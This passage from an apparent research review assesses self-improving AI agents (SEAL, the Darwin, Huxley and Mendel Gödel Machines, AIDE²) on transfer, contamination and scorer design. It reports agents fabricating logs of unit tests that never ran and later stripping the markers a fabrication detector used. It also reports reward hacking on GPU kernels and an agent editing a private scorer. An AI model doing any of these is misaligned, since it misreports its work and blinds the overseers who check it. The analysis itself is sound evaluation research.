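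Guo and colleagues tried two rules that leave the model in control of its tests. One forbids the model from weakening its tests, and the other requires each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, each rule led to a lower final score than the unprotected loop for four of six models. Neither rule compares the new program with the one it replaces.

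Their remedy, called SEAL, adds that comparison. It plays hidden audit games with the incumbent and the candidate, and accepts the candidate if

candidate's audit score ≥ incumbent's audit score − slack.

The model receives only SEAL's decision to accept or reject the change. If SEAL rejects the change, the old program and its old tests stay in place. The audit games are separate from those used for the final evaluation.

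The table gives average final scores on Breakout. The first column covers the five models with results for every rule. The second covers four models that each made the same number of proposals under every rule.

| Rule | Main comparison | Equal number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite replaces the old program | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| The model's own tests decide, and a rejected rewrite leaves the old program in place | 9.6 | 13.9 |
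| SEAL | 21.6 | 15.4 |
| SEAL, with audit scores revealed | 15.0 | – |

SEAL comes first in both columns, but the two columns support different explanations. In the main comparison, letting the model's own tests decide gained nothing. With equal numbers of proposals, it gained 6.2 points, compared with SEAL's 7.7, so most of the benefit there came from being able to keep an old program, and little from the outside audit. The main comparison has only three runs per model and rule, and the runs varied a lot, so the size of the audit's contribution remains uncertain.

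Revealing the audit scores made the results worse, as the theory of adaptive reuse predicts. But two-thirds of the drop came from one model, whose average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

SEAL also has the weaknesses of any finite test. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the score on the final evaluation games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The slack also allows small losses, which can add up because each accepted program becomes the next incumbent.

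A short calculation shows when outside evidence is unavoidable. Let D be the largest difference in the probability of any visible result between a harmless change and a harmful one. Then any rule based only on what the model can see satisfies

chance of rejecting a harmless change + chance of accepting a harmful one ≥ 1 − D.

If the results of the model's own tests look almost the same in both cases, with D at 0.2, one of the two error rates must be at least 40%. Good self-written tests have a larger D, which lowers this minimum. But if the tests fail to distinguish the two cases, rereading the same results more carefully can't make up for it.

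The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a system's own records can mislead it. In Zhang and colleagues' design, agents can't edit the code that stores versions and chooses which ones to develop further, but they can run their own tests while they work. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reported in its 2025 announcement that some agents wrote logs of successful unit tests that had never run, then treated those logs as real. When the researchers rewarded the system for reducing these fabrications, some versions removed the markers that the detector used. A fake log can't directly raise a benchmark score, because the benchmark runs its own tests, but the detector was vulnerable because it relied on output that the agent's own code controlled.

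### A loop without outside evidence

The extreme case is a model that trains its successor on nothing but its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out what happens in a simple version. Let Q be the model's distribution over outputs and R its successor's. Ordinary training minimises the successor's average log loss on the model's outputs, which is

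entropy of Q + divergence of R from Q.

The successor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when R equals Q. So under the training objective, the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q, and any difference from Q is an error.

With finite samples, the copy isn't exact. Suppose each generation draws N outputs and adopts their frequencies as its new distribution. The chance that two random outputs differ, a simple measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, an average of 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

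Even small amounts of outside data can correct such a loop. If a fraction *a* of each new distribution comes from the true one, each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *a*. Fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on reduce the error to 1% after 99 generations, even though the fraction itself has fallen to 1% by then. Fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall too quickly to ever remove more than half of the original error. The total amount of correction therefore matters more than the fraction in any one generation.

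Zenil and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion in their subtitle, that self-improvement and the "Singularity" are not near unless systems build and test explicit models such as programs or equations. The calculation covers only successors that imitate. If an outside scorer decides which outputs to train on, the target is no longer Q. They accept that chess programs can learn from games against themselves, and theorem provers from their own proofs, because the rules of chess and the proof checker stay outside the loop.

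They separately tested whether language models predict as an ideal mixture of all computer programs would. They ran 26 versions of models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences. After 24 digits, the best one had used 4.5 bits more than a simple code based on counting digits. A mixture that gave the counting code a weight of 10% could never fall more than 3.3 bits behind it. This is evidence about how trained models predict, but it doesn't test whether a self-modifying system can improve.

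### Letting the scorer improve

Even if the scorer stays outside the system's control, never changing it gives the system unlimited time to find its faults, and for some tasks no good scorer exists at the start. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves its scorers alongside the agents they score. One of its tasks is writing scientific papers. No benchmark can mark a new paper, but records of which papers human reviewers accepted make it possible to test an automated reviewer.

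The search runs in periods. In each period, one fixed AI reviewer scores every paper-writing agent while the system develops rival reviewers. At the end, all the reviewers judge the same set of labelled papers, called the anchor, and a rival takes over only if it does better than the current reviewer. When that happens, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, so it never adds up scores based on two different standards.

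The anchor limits how far the scorer can drift. If each reviewer's estimated accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate than the reviewer it replaces. This limit applies only to work like that in the anchor, which consists of labelled papers written by humans. But the reviewer has to judge papers by agents that the search has been selecting for high scores from that reviewer.

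In the experiments, a reviewer from a comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore added a second reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human ones, and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. But no human had judged the AI-written papers. Equal acceptance rates are right only if these papers are as good as the human ones, and rewarding every such rejection makes sense only if the previous reviewer was always wrong to accept the paper.

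The gains are also hard to separate from the reviewers' preferences. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best writing agent, compared with 21.8% from an agent developed under a fixed reviewer. One of the four came from the new system, but the gap remains without it, at 43.7% compared with 25.7%. However, one reviewer accepted only 5% of the best agent's papers, while another accepted 86%. All four probably ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, so they may share preferences that no human reviewer has.

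Mathematical proofs are a better test case, because the anchor there is the marks human graders gave to proofs of Olympiad problems. The evolved grader matched those marks more closely than the fixed graders did. The evidence for the proof-writing agent is much weaker. It averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand, but without the evolved grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

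For code, executable tests can score the finished agents. On the benchmark DeepSWE, the agent developed with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, and the one developed without it solved 75.0%. An evolving scorer can therefore be useful for guiding the search while executable tests measure the result. However, the lead may be only two tasks, because all the scores given for these agents are multiples of 1/28, which would fit a single run on 28 tasks.

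### Comparing sources of outside evidence

Outside evidence is worth more when it is less likely to share the loop's errors, but such evidence usually costs more.

| Source | What it can expose | Errors it may share with the loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another predictor or AI judge | Exploitation of one scorer's particular faults | Common assumptions, measurements or training data | Low, mostly computing |
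| Later-dated data | Knowledge of the test items from the base model's training | All the scorer's errors, if the same scorer marks the new items | Low to moderate, mostly waiting |
| Human assessment | Faults that a competent reader can recognise | Human biases that the system has learned to satisfy | Moderate to high for each item |
| Physical experiment | Wrong predictions about the world | Faults in the measurement, or a poor match between what it measures and what matters | Usually high, and often slow |

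Judging by the natural RNAs, a second predictor from the same family may add very little. Chen and colleagues would most like to add one that doesn't depend on the usual energy measurements, such as a model trained on known structures.

Later-dated data can be weak or strong evidence, depending on the scorer. Scoring new RNA targets with pKiss would repeat pKiss's errors. Weather forecasts can be checked independently against the next day's weather, and predicted protein structures against structures later determined in a laboratory.

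Experiments aren't always conclusive either. The B-factors in Wang and Buehler's study were physical measurements, but they reflected crystal packing as well as flexibility. Researchers could test the RNA designs with chemical probing, which indicates which bases are paired. ShapeKnots was built to combine such measurements with its calculations, but in Chen and colleagues' study it ran without probing data.

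The high cost per item matters less if the laboratory tests only final designs. A loop may score thousands of candidates with a predictor that takes little compute, and a laboratory can then test a random handful of the final designs. Suppose a laboratory made ten of the 43 RNA designs that passed pKiss, picked at random. If at least 70% of the 43 folded correctly, the chance that three or fewer of the ten would do so is at most about 1%. Ten experiments could therefore reveal an error as large as the one that ProbKnot's results suggest, although they couldn't detect a difference of a few points. If the developer then changes the program in response, the laboratory has to test new designs to evaluate the next version.

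## Do the gains of current self-modifying systems carry over to new tasks?

Coding agents have less trouble with faulty scorers than RNA design programs do, because running a program shows whether it passes its tests. Researchers have tried several self-modifying coding agents on new tasks, and the share of the gain that carries over varies widely.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. In each of 80 steps, one version of the agent studies its own failures, chooses a feature to add and rewrites its code. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, and builds most often on versions that score well and have few descendants.

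On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects, success rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Each new version tried 10 tasks and, if it could still edit code, 50 more. The strongest versions tried another 140. Results on all these tasks guided the search, so the 30-point gain was measured on the same tasks used to select versions.

The results on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, give a better idea of how much of the gain carries over to new tasks. The search used 50 of the exercises, and success on those rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all 225, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the agents scored the same on the 50 in the full test as they did in the search, they solved 25 of the other 175 at the start and 50 at the end. That is a gain of about 14 points on exercises the search didn't use, compared with 24 points on those it did, and it is still too large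 to attribute to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent transferred much less well, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. If both figures come from the same 200 tasks, the difference is nine tasks and could be due to chance. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

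The evolved agent was then tested with different language models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, it solved 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 23.0% for the original agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original. The changes therefore don't depend on one model's quirks. But the search had used these tasks too, so this test can't show whether the changes help on new ones.

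Some of the changes improved the tools, for example by letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

### The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the score the Darwin Gödel Machine uses correlated only weakly with the best score among an agent's later descendants (0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot). Their system scores an agent by the pooled successes and failures of its descendants so far, which raised the correlations to 0.78 and 0.63.

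In its largest run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine ran its agents on GPT-5 mini and used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for selection. Success on those tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The transfer test used SWE-bench Lite, which shares 93 of its 300 tasks with Verified. On the other 207, success rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or from 72 tasks to 83. If the initial and final agents had different results on 15% of these tasks, the standard error of this 5.3-point gain is 2.7 points. The gain on the 93 shared tasks was similar, at four tasks (4.3 points), so there is little sign that the agent had adapted to particular tasks.

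Wang, Piękos and colleagues call the result human-level design because the evolved agent did better than SWE-agent, a leading agent written by people. Using the same model, it solved one more of the 207 unseen tasks than SWE-agent did. They also tested it with a newer model on SWE-bench-Live, a more recent benchmark, where it solved 27.0% of the tasks and ranked first on the leaderboard. They give no SWE-bench-Live score for the original agent, so that result doesn't show how much the evolution contributed.

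*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes what an agent sees when it rewrites itself. Earlier systems show it the record of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it a different agent's attempt at the same task, or its own record on another task, which helps to tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. Liu and colleagues compared this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and allowing each system 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites. Each system evolved an agent on about 60 Polyglot exercises. The researchers then froze the agents and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

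| Agent | Polyglot, selection tasks | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Huxley | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

The Huxley agent gained 27 points on the selection tasks and lost about 1 point on average on the new benchmarks. The Mendel agent gained 42 points on the selection tasks and about 12 on the new ones. If each new benchmark had 60 tasks, which seems likely from the percentages, the Huxley agent solved only two fewer tasks on SWE-bench Pro, and the Mendel agent solved six more tasks on one new benchmark and eight more on the other.

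A weak result for one Huxley agent doesn't show that the method transfers badly. The budget here was 200 evaluations, compared with 800 in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' own comparison, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that costs limited the number of independent runs. The Mendel agent's gain held up well within Polyglot, where it solved 93.3% of all 225 exercises, almost exactly its score on the selection tasks.

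### A research agent that rewrites itself

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that runs a similar loop on an agent that does machine learning research. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent receives working code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. It edits the code, sees the new score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum on language-model calls and computing. It then submits one solution, which a separate program scores on data the agent never sees.

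Each version of the agent attempts every task in a set several times, and its grade is its average private score. The tasks involve training models, finding good heuristics for combinatorial problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The outer loop uses the grades to pick the best earlier version, rewrites its code, and keeps the rewrite if its grade is higher. The private data are held out from each solution, but they are a selection set for the agent because the grades determine which versions are kept.

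Keeping some data private within each task still affected which rewrites the loop accepted. About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the scores the agent could see, and failed only on the private data.

People at Weco AI, the company where the researchers work, developed the outer loop's agent over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days it produced 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent.

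Some of this rise is probably luck. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.007 as noise. If the noise in a grade has a standard deviation of 0.01, the luckiest of 100 equally good versions would score about 0.025 too high, which is a third of the recorded gain.

The final agent also includes a change to a scorer. On one task, the private scoring program crashed if even one test case failed, and the agent's patch lets the other cases count. The repair was sensible, but it can raise a solution's grade even when the solution hasn't improved. An agent couldn't have made this change in Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine, which keeps the scorer in a protected layer.

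### Four benchmarks outside the loop

Neither problem affects the next tests, which ran on four benchmarks that the loop never used. Three come from the same families as the selection tasks but share no tasks with them. ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench has research code from areas such as privacy and robustness. The fourth, WeatherBench 2, contains a kind of problem that the selection tasks did not include. Version 85 is the final agent, and version 47 is an earlier incumbent. The ± figures are standard errors.

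| Benchmark | Tasks × runs per task | Original agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (average percentile, 0 to 1) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement, %) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
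| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 clearly did better than the original agent on the three familiar benchmarks, by more than seven standard errors on ALE-Bench and about three and a half on each of the other two. These errors appear to cover only the variation between runs, so they don't show how the agents would do on other tasks of the same kind. The last rewrites, between versions 47 and 85, added less, and only the ALE-Bench score rose by more than noise would explain.

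The comparison with Weco's agent is much closer. Srikanth and colleagues correctly say that version 85 matches or exceeds it on all four benchmarks, but the lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and a fifth of a standard error on FML-Bench. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, where Weco's agent did no better than the simple agent at the start of the loop.

All these agents come from a single run of the outer loop. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites, but Srikanth and colleagues report no results on outside benchmarks for the agents from those runs. The small standard errors show that version 85 is better than its ancestor, but one tested run isn't enough to estimate how often such a loop would produce an agent that transfers this well.

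### One unfamiliar task

On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a weather model, the part that computes how the atmosphere moves. A scoring program compared the model's forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead with ERA5, a record of past weather. The score measures how much the edited core improves on the one the agent received. Weather forecasting and the optimisation of a physics engine are therefore one task here, and each agent attempted it three times.

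Versions 47 and 85 made the same kind of changes to the model's numerical methods in every run and scored about 0.8. The original agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. The rewrites seem to have made the search more reliable at finding a solution that the older agents could also reach. If all four agents were equally likely to find it, there would be about a 3% chance that eight successes in 12 runs would include all six runs of versions 47 and 85. That is reasonable evidence of a gain on this task, but a single task can't show that the agent is better at unfamiliar problems generally.

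### Where the gains came from

The original agent puts the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts keep growing. Version 85 uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run on ALE-Bench or FML-Bench its prompts were about 50 times shorter than the original's. It also switches among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and reworks its best solution using a different strategy every five steps.

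An agent with shorter prompts can make more attempts for the same money. This can't be the whole explanation, because version 85 still scored 4.9 points higher on FML-Bench, where every agent had the same limit of 100 steps. However, five of the original agent's 54 runs on that benchmark ended early because the prompt became too long for the model.

Srikanth and colleagues also raised the budget on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench from $5 to $20 per run and tried two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The gain on ALE-Bench appeared with every model. On MLE-Bench with Claude Fable 5, version 85 showed no detectable gain, scoring within one standard error of the original agent. The comparison at $20 also somewhat favors version 85, because 48 of the original agent's runs on ALE-Bench ended early with overlong prompts, a flaw that a programmer could have fixed without any evolution.

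Another test measured reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents wrote faster versions of kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into complete training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel that had seemed more than 2% faster then crashed or lost over half of its speed advantage. The rate fell from 55% of 38 cases for the original agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for Weco's agent.

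On 38 cases, that is a fall from 21 to 12, or about two standard errors, and a lead of three cases over Weco's agent. A kernel that isn't faster by itself can't count as reward hacking, so an agent that speeds up fewer kernels would also get a lower rate, even if it were no less prone to reward hacking. If the improvement is real, one plausible cause is that version 85 adds an instruction to its prompts to prefer solutions likely to work on data the model can't see.

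The loop is only fully recursive if the improved agent is also better at improving agents, which is itself a new task. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues used version 47 to control the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps and Weco's agent in three others. All six runs started by rewriting version 47. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 in control and 0.782 with Weco's agent. The runs controlled by version 47 got near their final grade in about 20 steps and the others in about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

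### The same budget without evolution

Srikanth and colleagues gave the old and new agents equal budgets on each task. Another way to control for computation is to spend the evolution budget on more attempts at each task by the original agent. In their study of harness evolution, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of spending five rounds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs for each.

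| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness, evolved on all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness, revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the agent chooses which attempt to submit if the attempts are independent, and the other methods submit their last attempt. In this setting, evolving one harness for all the tasks did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged (69.7% versus 75.3% success with GPT-5.4). With test results, all the methods solved many more tasks, but both kinds of harness change still did worse than one of the simpler methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain from harness evolution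 comes from making several attempts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution because five attempts cost five times as much on every new task, whereas a developer pays to evolve a harness once and can then use it on any number of tasks. A reusable harness might be worth having even if it isn't the best way to solve these 89 tasks, but the evidence for that is also weak. With one attempt per task, the harness evolved with test results solved 69.7%, only 2.1 percentage points more than the original, on the same tasks that had guided its evolution. Wang and colleagues also found that its advantage did not generalise to tasks outside the search.

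However, five rounds is a short search compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds and AIDE²'s 99 rewrites. The result is therefore strong evidence against brief harness evolution on Terminal-Bench, but much weaker evidence against long searches.

Wang and colleagues did find tasks where changing the harness helped. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing, revising the harness for each game beat revising the attempts by 80% on an equal budget. On the games in the EdgeBench benchmark, the margin was 11%. The researchers suggest that games suit this method because they are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. But each harness was tested on the same game it had been adapted to, so these gains don't show transfer to new tasks.

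### Other explanations for a gain

Even when compute is equal, an apparent gain may reflect variation in the original system's score from one measurement to the next. Wang and colleagues measured the original harness twice with GPT-5.4 mini, averaging two runs each time, and it solved 59.4% of the tasks in one measurement and 56.9% in the other. This difference of 2.5 points is larger than the 2.1 points that evolution added. Researchers who compare a new agent with an old recorded score can mistake such variation for progress, so they need to rerun the original alongside the new agent.

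The scores may also have done little to guide the search. The model that writes the changes was trained on a lot of text about building agents, so its changes might help regardless of which ones the loop kept. With Qwen3.5-4B, for example, Hu and Tang got nearly all of the final gain from the first rewrite. An undirected search tests for this by generating the same number of changes without using scores to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues came close to this test with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always builds on its latest agent, regardless of its score. It did worse than the full system on both benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of which agent to build on mattered. In a second comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, and the gains levelled off early.

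Srikanth and colleagues make no comparison of this kind. One of the accepted changes in AIDE² chooses between strategies with a rule published in 2002, which balances options that have worked well against options that have rarely been tried. Claude Opus 4.7 could have suggested this rule without seeing any grades. In that case, the gain on new tasks would still be real, but it would come from the model's existing knowledge, not from the loop.

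Running a finished agent ten times on each task shows how reliably that agent performs. Finding out whether the search method usually works requires repeating the whole search several times, which takes far longer. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, takes about two weeks.

Changing the base model tests whether an improvement depends on one particular model. Liu and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the Mendel agent raised success from 45.0% to 75.0%. But like Zhang and colleagues, they used the tasks that had guided the search. Srikanth and colleagues changed both the model and the tasks, running all the agents on GPT-5.4 for FML-Bench and on Gemini 3.1 Pro for WeatherBench 2. The gain on FML-Bench therefore can't depend on the particular tasks used for selection or on Gemini 3 Flash.

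Many studies seem to lack such comparisons. Hu and Tang cite L. Arce's 2026 review of 41 papers, *Most self-improving LLM-agent papers fail two or more evaluation traps*, which found that authors commonly omit controls needed for a valid conclusion. A missing control leaves another explanation possible, but it doesn't show that the reported gain is false.

### Tasks the model had already seen

None of these controls deals with contamination, the base model's earlier training on the test tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, reporting that frontier models had been trained on some of its problems. The tasks come from public software projects, so a model's training data may include both a problem and its solution.

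Contamination can inflate a measured gain even though the old and new agents run on the same model, because a better harness can make more use of what the model remembers. Suppose the model has memorised the solutions to 20% of the tasks. The original agent finds the right file, and so recalls the solution, in half of these cases, and the evolved agent does so in all of them. The success rate rises by 10 percentage points even if the evolved agent is no better on the other 80%. Contamination can also hide a real gain, because the evolved agent can't improve on tasks that the original agent already solves from memory.

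The audit therefore makes the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% harder to interpret, though it doesn't refute it. The same doubt applies to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's results on SWE-bench Lite. The search didn't use the 207 Lite tasks outside the Verified set, but they belong to the same public collection, and the model may have trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues think models are less likely to have trained on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. The Darwin agent that evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, which is better evidence of general improvement than any of its SWE-bench scores. Liu and colleagues accept that their own benchmarks may overlap with the models' training data. The more recent tasks in SWE-bench-Live could provide a direct check, but someone would first have to run the original Huxley agent on them with the same model as the evolved agent.
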